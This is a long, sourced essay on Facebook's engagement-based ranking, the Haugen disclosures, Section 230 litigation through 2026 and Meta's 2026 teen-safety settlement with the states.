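In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching video was worse for people's well-being than talking to each other, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reported that the change was also a response to a fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

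The company measured success in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. These points were then multiplied according to how closely the two people were connected. Before any multiplier, four significant comments, even angry ones, were worth more than 100 likes.

The change achieved much of what Facebook wanted. In tests in August 2018, time on the site fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Posts from close friends were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. But company researchers learned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 percent negative because of the new ranking.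 Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India described similar pressures. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff had to "make bad content or underperform".

Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and the parties may have been glad to blame an algorithm for their own choices. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. But Facebook's researchers described how parties and publishers changed what they wrote for everyone, which the experiments on individual users' feeds could not detect.

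In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts that reached people through long chains of reshares. Staff later traced this spread to a boost that the software gave posts when it predicted that people further down such a chain would share or comment on them. Removing the boost for political and health posts reduced false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to adopt it if it materially reduced interactions, according to her memo. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

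The documents give a fuller history of one weight, for the "angry" reaction. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post investigation, reconstructed it:

| When | Weight of "angry" (a like = 1) | Weight of "love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook staff suspected early on that rewarding strong reactions might also promote spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Several proposals to reduce the weight of angry reactions in ranking posts failed before Facebook first cut it in 2020. When the weight reached zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

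Reason (2021) objected that the press had made too much of anger. It argued that the formula had mostly rewarded affection, since people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. That is true of reactions in total, but a feed ranks individual posts, and the posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately bad.

Facebook's system for holding back harmful posts could halve a post's score, which was enough for an ordinary post with a score of a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so those posts would still appear at the top of the feed after their scores were halved.

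### The Haugen disclosures

The public learned of all this because Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving Facebook in 2021. She had joined in 2019 because someone close to her had become radicalised online, according to her written *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021). On 5 October 2021 she testified to a US Senate subcommittee. In her *Opening Statement to Senate Committee on Commerce, Science & Transportation* (2021), she accused the company's leaders of knowing how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but refusing to do so because they put profits first.

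Zuckerberg defended the company in a post that night, as McGregor (2021) reported for Fortune in *Mark Zuckerberg says he's 'proud of everything' Facebook does*. Another company representative told Michigan Public (2021) that the accusation of promoting polarising content was "a bit unfounded", saying that Facebook designed its products to give people meaningful and positive experiences.

The documents support Haugen's claim that staff had found workable fixes, but they support the claim about profits less consistently. Zuckerberg did weigh Stepanov's proposal against the loss of interactions, but managers kept the "angry" weight partly because they were wary of treating one emotion as worse than another. Some staff argued that anger was a normal human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on it. The company therefore delayed a change that turned out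 not to reduce activity. A regulator who assumed that companies resist only expensive fixes would have missed this case.

### The $5 billion penalty

The largest outside sanction of the period was for misuse of personal data. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. Only about 270,000 people had installed the quiz app, but Facebook also let it collect information about their friends. The Guardian reported in December 2015 that the firm was using such data for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. The story became a worldwide scandal in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former employee, described the operation in detail.

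In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it accused Facebook of breaking a binding 2012 order in which the company had agreed not to mislead users about their privacy. Even with that order in place, the penalty came three years and seven months after the first report.

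The settlement also required Facebook's board to have a privacy committee and Zuckerberg to certify regularly that the company was complying. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, partly because it did not change the company's business model. The settlement did not address how Facebook ranked posts or whether the company had staff who could read Burmese.

### Measures that appear to have worked

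Antonina Vykhrest, a former member of TikTok's safety teams, recalls in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025) how the scandals over Cambridge Analytica, Russian election interference and Myanmar turned opinion against the industry around 2018. Companies had already begun to share digital fingerprints of known terrorist propaganda videos and images so that each could recognise them. Vykhrest notes that this took years to arrange, while the Islamic State posted freely.

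YouTube made the best-known change to recommendations. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules or misinformed people in harmful ways, such as by promoting fake cures for serious illnesses. That December it reported that Americans were spending an average of 70 percent less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to. YouTube had reduced exposure to these videos without removing them. The figure is YouTube's own and depends on its judgement of what is borderline. It also leaves out people who subscribed to the channels or followed links from elsewhere.

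Facebook's main institutional experiment was the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that began taking cases in October 2020. It can overrule the company on whether a post stays up and can recommend changes to the company's rules. By the end of 2021, users had sent it more than a million appeals, and it had decided 20 cases, overturning the company's decision in 14. A panel this small can correct a rule or expose a bad practice, but it cannot check the millions of decisions the company makes each week. It also cannot set the weights that determine how the feed ranks posts.

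Two members of Meta's Oversight Board, Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, credit Meta with being the only social media company to submit to meaningful outside oversight. They have a stake in that judgement, but they acknowledge that Meta created the board to get out of the "hotseat". In their view, automated moderation has become more accurate on the main platforms, but whistleblowers have still exposed companies that put profit before protection.

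### Cuts and reversals

No law required most of these measures, so a new owner or a change of political climate could undo them. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees within days, saying the company was losing more than $4 million a day. He objected to much of its moderation on free-speech grounds. He promised a new council with diverse views to advise on moderation, and two months later the company dissolved its existing advisory council. In January 2024 Australia's online safety regulator reported that X had cut its trust and safety staff by 30 percent worldwide, and the engineers among them by 80 percent. Carozza and Nossel note that X still removes child exploitation and harassment.

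Meta reversed course in January 2025. Zuckerberg announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users, as on X. Outside organisations had rated the accuracy of posts under the programme since 2016, and Zuckerberg said they had been too politically biased. Meta also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and refocused its automated systems on illegal material and the most serious violations.

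The company's other reason was mistaken removals. It estimated that one or two of every ten posts it removed might not have broken its rules. It was removing millions of posts a day, so that would mean many people were wrongly silenced. But removing fewer posts does not always mean that more people speak. BSR's interviewees in Myanmar described activists and minorities censoring themselves because of abuse on Facebook.

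The effect on enforcement was large. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) compares Meta's own figures for the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. Facebook's removals for hateful conduct fell by about 80 percent, from 12.2 million to 2.5 million, and those for violence and incitement fell by about 88 percent, from 11.5 million to 1.4 million. If a fifth of the earlier removals had been mistakes, eliminating all those mistakes would have cut the totals by only 20 percent. The rest of the drop must have other causes, such as the narrower rules, less automated detection, or changes in what people posted. The figures don't show how much each contributed or how much more hate speech users saw.

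Human Rights Myanmar also tested the system directly by collecting 232 Facebook posts, between August 2025 and July 2026, that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. More than half targeted the Rohingya. After a month, 132 of the posts were gone, removed by Facebook or deleted by the people who posted them. That is an improvement on 2014, although the group chose the posts itself and has no comparable figure from before the 2025 changes. Explicit calls for violence made up about 1 percent of the Facebook sample, compared with 13 percent of the posts the group found on Telegram and TikTok.

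The group then used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar to report the 100 posts that remained. Facebook removed three, then 13 more on appeal, and left 84 up. Many of the rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, so the researchers suspected, but could not confirm, that the system was closing old reports without anyone assessing them. The result matters more since 2025 because Facebook now relies more on users to find hateful posts. Of the hateful conduct it removed in late 2024, its systems found 95 percent before anyone reported it. A year later, they found between 66 and 74 percent. In Myanmar, a report and an appeal together took a median of ten and a half days, by which time most of the people who would ever see a post had probably seen it.

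## Section 230 and legal immunity in the United States

The Rohingya refugees who sued Meta over the violence in Myanmar lost on appeal in April 2026. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that Section 230 barred their claims even if every allegation was true. It did not decide whether Meta had contributed to the killings. Congress had passed Section 230 thirty years earlier to solve a problem with online bulletin boards.

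### The problem in 1996

Under American libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is responsible for a libellous letter it prints, because its editors chose to print it. A distributor such as a bookshop is responsible for a libellous book only if it knew, or had reason to know, about the libel. In 1991 a federal judge in New York treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it had not reviewed the newsletter at issue before it appeared. Four years later a New York state court classed a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher because it screened its bulletin boards for offensive posts, so Prodigy faced liability for an anonymous post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. Together, the rulings made it legally safer for a service to remove nothing than to screen posts and miss a libellous one.

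Congress worried that such rulings had "created a perverse incentive not to moderate", according to the Ninth Circuit in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Under the main clause of Section 230, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A second clause protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. Section 230's protection has never extended to federal criminal law or intellectual property.

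The wording left open whether a service could still be liable as a distributor, like the bookshop, once someone had told it about a harmful post. Kenneth Zeran's case settled the question. An unknown person posted an advertisement on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Zeran's home number for orders. According to the *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* entry in EFF's Internet Law Treatise, Zeran called the company repeatedly over four days while abusive calls kept coming, then sued it for removing the messages too slowly. In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, held that Section 230 ruled out distributor liability too. It reasoned that if a complaint created liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about, because investigating each complaint would cost more.

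A critique of *Zeran v. AOL* on the legal site FindLaw argues that the court turned a law meant to encourage screening into a general protection for free speech. Other courts nevertheless adopted this broad reading, which gives a company that ignores a specific warning the same protection as one that never received any. This removed one legal reason for Facebook to act on the warnings it received about Myanmar.

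### Ranking as publishing

The posts harassing Zeran were on a message board that readers had to visit to see them. Recommender systems choose which posts to show people, so courts had to decide whether this still counted as publishing.

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families argued that Facebook's software had recommended Hamas's posts and introduced its supporters to each other. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held 2–1 that arranging and recommending other people's content is part of publishing it, so Section 230 barred the claims. Judge Robert Katzmann dissented, arguing that Facebook was sending its own message when it suggested a friend or a group. The next month, the Ninth Circuit reached the majority's conclusion in *Dyroff*, a case about a website that used machine learning to recommend discussion groups. The Ninth Circuit's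 precedents matter more than most because many of the largest platforms have their headquarters in its territory.

### The first exceptions

Snapchat once had a filter that displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Parents of two of the men sued Snap, arguing that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for reaching a high enough speed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim that Snap had negligently designed the filter, because Snap could have removed it without changing anything its users posted. This reasoning is the legal basis for design claims, which are lawsuits that blame a product's features rather than its users' content.

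In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers platforms' recommendations. The question arose in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube, but the Court said the complaint appeared to fail anyway under *Twitter v. Taamneh*, decided the same day. In *Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of helping the Islamic State. The Court held unanimously that the companies did not aid and abet the attack by letting the group use services open to everyone, with software that treated its videos like any others.

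*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned the opposite complaint, that platforms removed too much. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It also explained that the First Amendment protects the "expressive choices" a platform makes when it applies its own standards to decide which posts a feed shows and in what order.

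Two months later the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, used that reasoning against a platform. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to choke themselves, after TikTok recommended a video of it to her. Her mother sued, and in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) the court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. Section 230 covers only information provided by someone else, so it did not bar claims about the recommendations.

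Treating a feed as the platform's own expression protected platforms from state laws in *Moody* and exposed one to a lawsuit in *Anderson*. The two results are compatible if a company's expression can never also be the publication of someone else's words, but a newspaper does both when it chooses which readers' letters to print. Critics of *Anderson* think the Third Circuit confused having a right to choose content with having written it. A New York appeals court rejected the Third Circuit's reasoning in July 2025, joining what the law firm Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) calls a growing list of courts that disagree with it.

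*Moody* also supports the *Anderson* ruling less than the court assumed. The Supreme Court expressly did not address feeds that respond only to user behavior and apply none of the company's own content standards. If TikTok's feed works mostly that way, *Moody* does not establish that the feed is TikTok's speech. That would help TikTok claim immunity under Section 230 but weaken its First Amendment defense, because it would have little speech of its own to protect. Even after TikTok lost immunity, Anderson's mother still had to prove that the company had broken a legal duty and caused the death.

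### Appeals in 2026

The Rohingya refugees blamed Facebook for rewarding hateful posts with likes and comments and then showing them to more people. The Ninth Circuit followed *Dyroff* and held that both complaints treated Meta as the publisher of users' posts. The refugees also complained about the English-only form for reporting posts. That claim might have survived under a 2025 ruling in a case against Twitter, but their lawyers forfeited it by not addressing it in their reply brief.

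All three judges agreed that precedent required this result, but each wrote or joined an opinion criticizing the precedent's reading of Section 230 as too broad. Two of them, Marsha Berzon and William Fletcher, urged the full court to reconsider the precedent and endorsed the reasoning in *Anderson*. The refugees asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

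In November the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) showed how narrow the opening for plaintiffs still was. A victim of sex trafficking had sued over several features of Instagram:

| What she blamed | Does Section 230 bar the claim? | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to ban traffickers | Yes | Reviewing users' profiles is part of publishing |
| Algorithms that connected traffickers with vulnerable users | Yes | So is recommending connections |
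| No identity or age checks at sign-up | Yes | The checks are tied to Meta's role as publisher |
| No warning that trafficking was common | Yes | A publisher has no duty to warn of a general danger |
| No adequate tool for reporting trafficking | No | Meta could improve the tool without monitoring posts |

The ruling does not bind later courts, and the trial judge must still decide whether the surviving claim is valid under California law. The court also rejected the argument that *Moody* had overruled *Dyroff*. Courts therefore still differ on whether Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations, the most important question for recommender systems, and the law can block a claim in San Francisco that could proceed in Philadelphia.

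New York's highest court avoided the question. In May 2022 a gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and relatives sued the platforms, alleging that addictive feeds had helped to radicalise him. A lower court dismissed the suits under Section 230 and the First Amendment. On 23 November 2026 the state's Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal by four votes to three (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, Associated Press). It ruled for Meta, Google and Reddit on causation, holding that the murders were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their products.

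The law professor Eric Goldman notes that the majority limited its ruling to a case where the features allegedly harmed the killer rather than the people suing (Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the deciding vote, had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could link a platform's design to harm to young users' mental health. An ordinary addiction suit therefore remains possible in New York.

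### The case for keeping immunity

Suppose a small forum earns one cent from a post that someone complains about. If leaving the post up carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend, the expected cost is $5, or 500 times what the post earns. The forum will delete the post even if it is lawful and true, and even if the complaint came from a politician or business that disliked being criticized. The forum has little reason to resist because the person who wrote the post bears most of the loss from its deletion.

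The expense of fighting such suits gives companies a reason to delete users' speech even if they would eventually win. Defenders of Section 230 therefore objected strongly in August 2026 when the Ninth Circuit ruled, in litigation involving thousands of suits over Facebook and Instagram, that the law is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. As a result, a company can't appeal immediately as of right when a trial judge refuses to dismiss. Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that services without Meta's money would take down users' speech to avoid the cost of litigation (Cope (2026), *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). The technology blog Techdirt made a similar point in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). Trial judges can still dismiss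 weak suits at the start, however, so the added burden falls on services whose judge wrongly refuses to dismiss or whose case is hard to classify.

Repealing Section 230 would do less about harmful posts than many supporters of repeal expect. The First Amendment protects most hateful speech and much false speech, so companies would often still win lawsuits over such posts, though the cases would take longer and cost more to defend.

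The Knight First Amendment Institute's brief in the Buffalo case, *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), proposed a compromise. Companies would keep immunity for recommendations unless the recommendations contributed materially to what made the conduct illegal, beyond spreading a post more widely. Companies could still be sued over design decisions that can be separated from publishing. This would protect a forum that sorts posts by popularity, but it would also have left the Rohingya without a claim over ranking, because their complaint centered on amplification.

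### FOSTA, the exception of 2018

Congress has cut back the immunity once. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston ruled that Section 230 protected Backpage, a classified advertising site, from a suit by women whom traffickers had advertised there when they were minors. Two years later Congress enacted the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which passed the Senate 97 to 2. The act removed Section 230's protection against some civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution.

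Craigslist closed its entire personals section within days of the Senate vote on FOSTA, before the bill became law, although many people had been using the section for lawful dating. Defenders of immunity predict this kind of over-removal. The FBI used criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked to seize Backpage five days before the president signed the bill.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had used the new crime only once by March 2021. They had already succeeded with racketeering and money-laundering charges. No court had awarded a victim civil damages under the law. The market had also scattered, partly to sites hosted abroad, which made it harder for police to gather tips and evidence. Many of the sex workers Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed for *Erased* (2020) reported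 less stable incomes after the law and the loss of Backpage, and some reported more violence from clients. Blunt and Wolf worked with an advocacy group and did not use a random sample, so the survey is better evidence that these harms occurred than of how common they were.

Courts have also read FOSTA's exception to Section 230 narrowly. In a 2022 case against Reddit, the Ninth Circuit required victims to show that the website's own conduct amounted to the crime of trafficking, not merely that it had profited from users who committed it. Congress passed FOSTA quickly by the standards of American technology law, but there is little evidence that it helped trafficking victims. The law is a poor guide to rules on product design, because a company can remove a feature such as a speed filter without deleting anyone's posts.

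### Proposals to repeal or replace it

Donald Trump and Joe Biden both called for the repeal of Section 230 in 2020. That December, Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal the law, and Congress overrode him. A draft from Senator Warner's office is narrower. It would remove protection for content that a company was paid to carry, and would require the company to prove that it qualifies for immunity.

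Other proposals set an expiry date. In 2024 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed ending Section 230 at the end of 2025. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a bill to repeal it two years after enactment. The deadline is meant to make the companies negotiate, since they would lose all their Section 230 immunity if Congress passed no replacement. Small services and individual users would also lose their protection on the same day.

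Democrats and Republicans who agree on repeal often want different things from it, which their agreement has hidden. Many Democrats want platforms to remove more content, while many Republicans want them to remove less. Courts were still applying Section 230 in November 2026. That month, senators hoped to attach online safety legislation to another defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

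## The design lawsuits and Meta's $17.1 billion settlement

While Congress argued over Section 230, plaintiffs' lawyers used the Snapchat speed-filter ruling, which had allowed claims over product design to proceed. By August 2026, Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap faced thousands of these claims. Reuters' *What's the latest in the trials* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs include more than 1,000 school districts and nearly every state, and that more than 3,300 suits, most of them brought by individuals, are in one Los Angeles court. The companies deny that their products have contributed to a mental health crisis among young people.

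### Two courts and thousands of claims

No court could hold thousands of full trials, so judges grouped the claims. One group is in California state court in Los Angeles. The other is in federal court in Oakland, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has overseen cases from around the country since 2022 (Bansal 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The Oakland group includes claims from school districts and a smaller number of individuals, as well as a joint case brought by 29 states.

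Plaintiffs whose cases are grouped share a judge, a body of evidence and rulings on the law, but each still has to prove his or her own case, unlike in a class action, where one judgment covers everybody. The courts choose a few claims for bellwether trials, and both sides use the results to estimate what the rest might be worth. Repeated losses give the companies a reason to settle the remaining claims in bulk, or the plaintiffs' lawyers a reason to give up.

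### What a plaintiff must prove

A person injured by a product can usually sue in two ways. Under strict liability, the plaintiff must show that the product's design was defective, however careful the maker was. Under negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. In 2023 the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, rejected the strict liability claims because she did not consider an app a product in the traditional sense, but she let the negligence claims go ahead. Judge Gonzalez Rogers assessed the apps feature by feature and allowed some defect claims.

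Failure to warn is a separate claim. The plaintiff has to show that the company knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognise, that it did not warn them, and that a warning would have made a difference. A company can lose on this claim even if the feature itself was reasonable to offer.

Causation is harder. A plaintiff must show that the features can cause the illness at all, and also that they did so in this particular person. Statistics about populations help only a little with an individual. Suppose that 10 in every 100 light users are depressed and 20 in every 100 heavy users, and that the app accounts for the whole difference. Ten of those 20 depressed heavy users would have been depressed anyway, so the chance that the app made the difference for any one of them is 50 percent. As a formula:

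chance that the app caused a given case = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

Relative risk is how many times more common the illness is among heavy users than among light users. It was about 2 in the British study of 14-year-olds. Even if the whole correlation were causal, the chance that heavy use caused an average plaintiff's illness would be about 50 percent, and the standard in a civil case is "more likely than not". Smokers get lung cancer 15 to 30 times as often as non-smokers, so the chance that smoking caused a smoker's lung cancer is 93 to 97 percent.

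California law is more generous to plaintiffs than this arithmetic suggests. The company's conduct has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only one, so a plaintiff can admit that an unhappy home also contributed. Jurors also hear about one person's life, including when the symptoms began and what that person was doing online at the time.

State attorneys general have an easier task because they can collect penalties without proving that Instagram made any particular child ill. They sue under consumer-protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead the public or treat it unfairly. The 29 states suing in Oakland also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, which breaks a federal privacy law whether or not it harms the children.

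### Two verdicts in March 2026

The first individual plaintiff whose case reached a verdict was a 20-year-old Californian identified in court papers as K.G.M. She started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine, and said her addiction to them led to depression and anxiety. Her lawyers blamed endless scrolling, videos that start by themselves, notifications, like counts and filters that alter the user's face. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as the defendants. Because of Section 230, jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

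Addiction experts testified for K.G.M. that such features can be addictive for children. Meta answered that her troubles came from a turbulent family life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Google argued that YouTube is closer to television than to a social network.

Jurors also saw internal documents, including emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg set goals for large increases in the time people spent on Meta's apps. Zuckerberg testified that the company had since changed its approach. According to a 2018 presentation, the company "must bring them in as tweens" to win with teenagers, although its rules required users to be at least 13. Other documents dealt with filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, which Meta had suspended and then allowed again despite warnings that they could harm girls. Documents of this kind are good evidence of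 what a company wanted and knew, and so of negligence, but they provide little evidence about whether Instagram caused one woman's depression.

On 25 March the jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million for her losses and another $3 million to punish the companies. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. In June the trial judge refused to throw out the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and in July both companies appealed. They could win if the appeals court decides that features such as endless scrolling can't be separated from the posts they deliver.

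The $6 million that K.G.M. won is a negligible sum for Meta and Google. But if all 3,300 plaintiffs in Los Angeles won the same amount, Meta would owe $13.9 billion and Google $5.9 billion. These totals show the scale of the risk but are not a forecast, since lawyers on both sides try to get a strong case heard first, and many of the other plaintiffs would lose or win less.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The state argued that Meta had left young people exposed to sexual exploitation on its apps and had misled the public about their safety. In a second phase, a judge sitting without a jury found that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million and adopt youth-safety measures. Meta said it would appeal.

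New Mexico therefore won both money and product changes from a company that was still resisting. If the orders survive the appeal, they will be stronger evidence than any settlement that American courts can make a company redesign its platform. The orders also gave Meta an idea of what losing to a state might cost. New Mexico, with about two million people, won $942 million, while Virginia, with roughly four times as many, later accepted $353 million.

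### The agreement of August 2026

The 29 states had sued Meta in October 2023. Judge Gonzalez Rogers mostly refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first with their consumer-protection claims, and the court was also to hear all 29 states' privacy claims. Eight jurors would advise the judge, who would decide the case herself.

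It lasted little more than a week. On 26 August the two sides asked her to approve a settlement. They had been negotiating it for more than two years, with technical experts as well as lawyers, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). Meta disputed the states' claims and admitted no wrongdoing.

News reports gave different numbers of states because they counted different groups. Twenty-nine states were plaintiffs in the Oakland case. The settlement was open to others, and 47 states joined it, along with the District of Columbia and three territories, for a total of 51 attorneys general. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion. Some accounts included Texas, and so gave totals of 48 states, 52 attorneys general and about $18 billion.

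The main terms below come from *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), *What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (The Star, 2026) and Meta's own announcement (2026).

| Subject | What Meta must do for teenagers on Instagram and Facebook |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Set a default limit of two hours, which teenagers cannot turn off |
| Night | Block access by default |
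| Notifications | Restrict them at night and mute them during school hours |
| Feed | Offer a chronological feed that is not personalised |
| Likes and reactions | Hide the counts by default |
| Filters | Bar certain filters that imitate cosmetic procedures |
| Long sessions | Show prompts to take a break |
| Parents | Provide more tools for supervision |
| Age | Within a year, tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart to a set standard of accuracy |

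Most of the other terms depend on the last, which requires age assurance. This covers any method of establishing a user's age, from asking for a birth date to estimating age from a face. Meta can limit a 15-year-old to two hours only if it knows the account belongs to a 15-year-old, and a child who claims to be 19 keeps the adult version. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement would test how well such methods perform and how companies deal with people they misclassify.

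The settlement gave the states some things they might not have won in court. In 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 barred private plaintiffs from suing over endless feeds and the lack of night-time blocks and default time limits, because the remedy would be to show users fewer posts. Meta has now agreed to time limits and a night-time block, but its feed is still endless.

### Why $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap

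Meta guaranteed $12 billion of the settlement, and the other roughly $5 billion depends on whether its three main rivals become bound by "substantively equivalent obligations" towards teenagers and take on comparable payments. If they do, Meta must also lengthen the night-time block and tighten the daily limit.

The condition makes sense because a teenager who reaches Instagram's limit may open TikTok instead. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, people who left Instagram spent all the time they gained on other apps. Meta says the protections "will only be truly effective" if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. It has a commercial interest in saying so, because otherwise it alone would have to send teenagers away after two hours. But their adoption would cost Meta $5 billion, so its public request suggests that it considers losing young users to rivals the more serious threat. The states now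 stand to gain up to $5 billion by pursuing the other companies.

The arrangement also has a weakness, because it lets Meta's competitors influence how much protection Instagram's users get. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap hold out, Meta pays less and the limits stay looser.

### Who will check

An outside auditor, acceptable to both Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general, will check whether the company is complying. The auditor can interview staff, inspect systems and see raw data and internal messages, and can take concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it. Otherwise the auditor's recommendations are non-binding.

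The terms bind Meta because they are part of a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. If Meta broke one, it would be disobeying a court, which is much worse for the company than breaking a public promise. The Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion fine in 2019 was also based on an earlier order.

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit for people who have worked on platform safety, pointed out that the states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and researchers are unlikely to see the data, so the public may learn whether usage among 14-year-olds has fallen only if Meta or a state chooses to publish the figure. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a group that campaigns on children's behalf, was more hopeful and expected the auditor to ensure that the protections work.

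It is too early to see any effect. The judge entered the order on the day she received it, and the deadlines run from 27 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The chronological option is therefore due in late December 2026, and the daily and night-time limits are due around the end of February 2027. By early December there was no public report that Meta had carried out these terms.

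### What supporters and critics made of it

James Steyer, who runs the children's media group Common Sense Media, thought Zuckerberg had seen "the hammer coming down" from damaging trial evidence and a California bill. He saw the settlement as proof that the prospect of paying real money works. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance welcomed the design changes, which he said young people had long demanded. He expected that hiding like counts, muting notifications and letting users turn off the algorithmic feed would reduce compulsive use and constant comparison with others.

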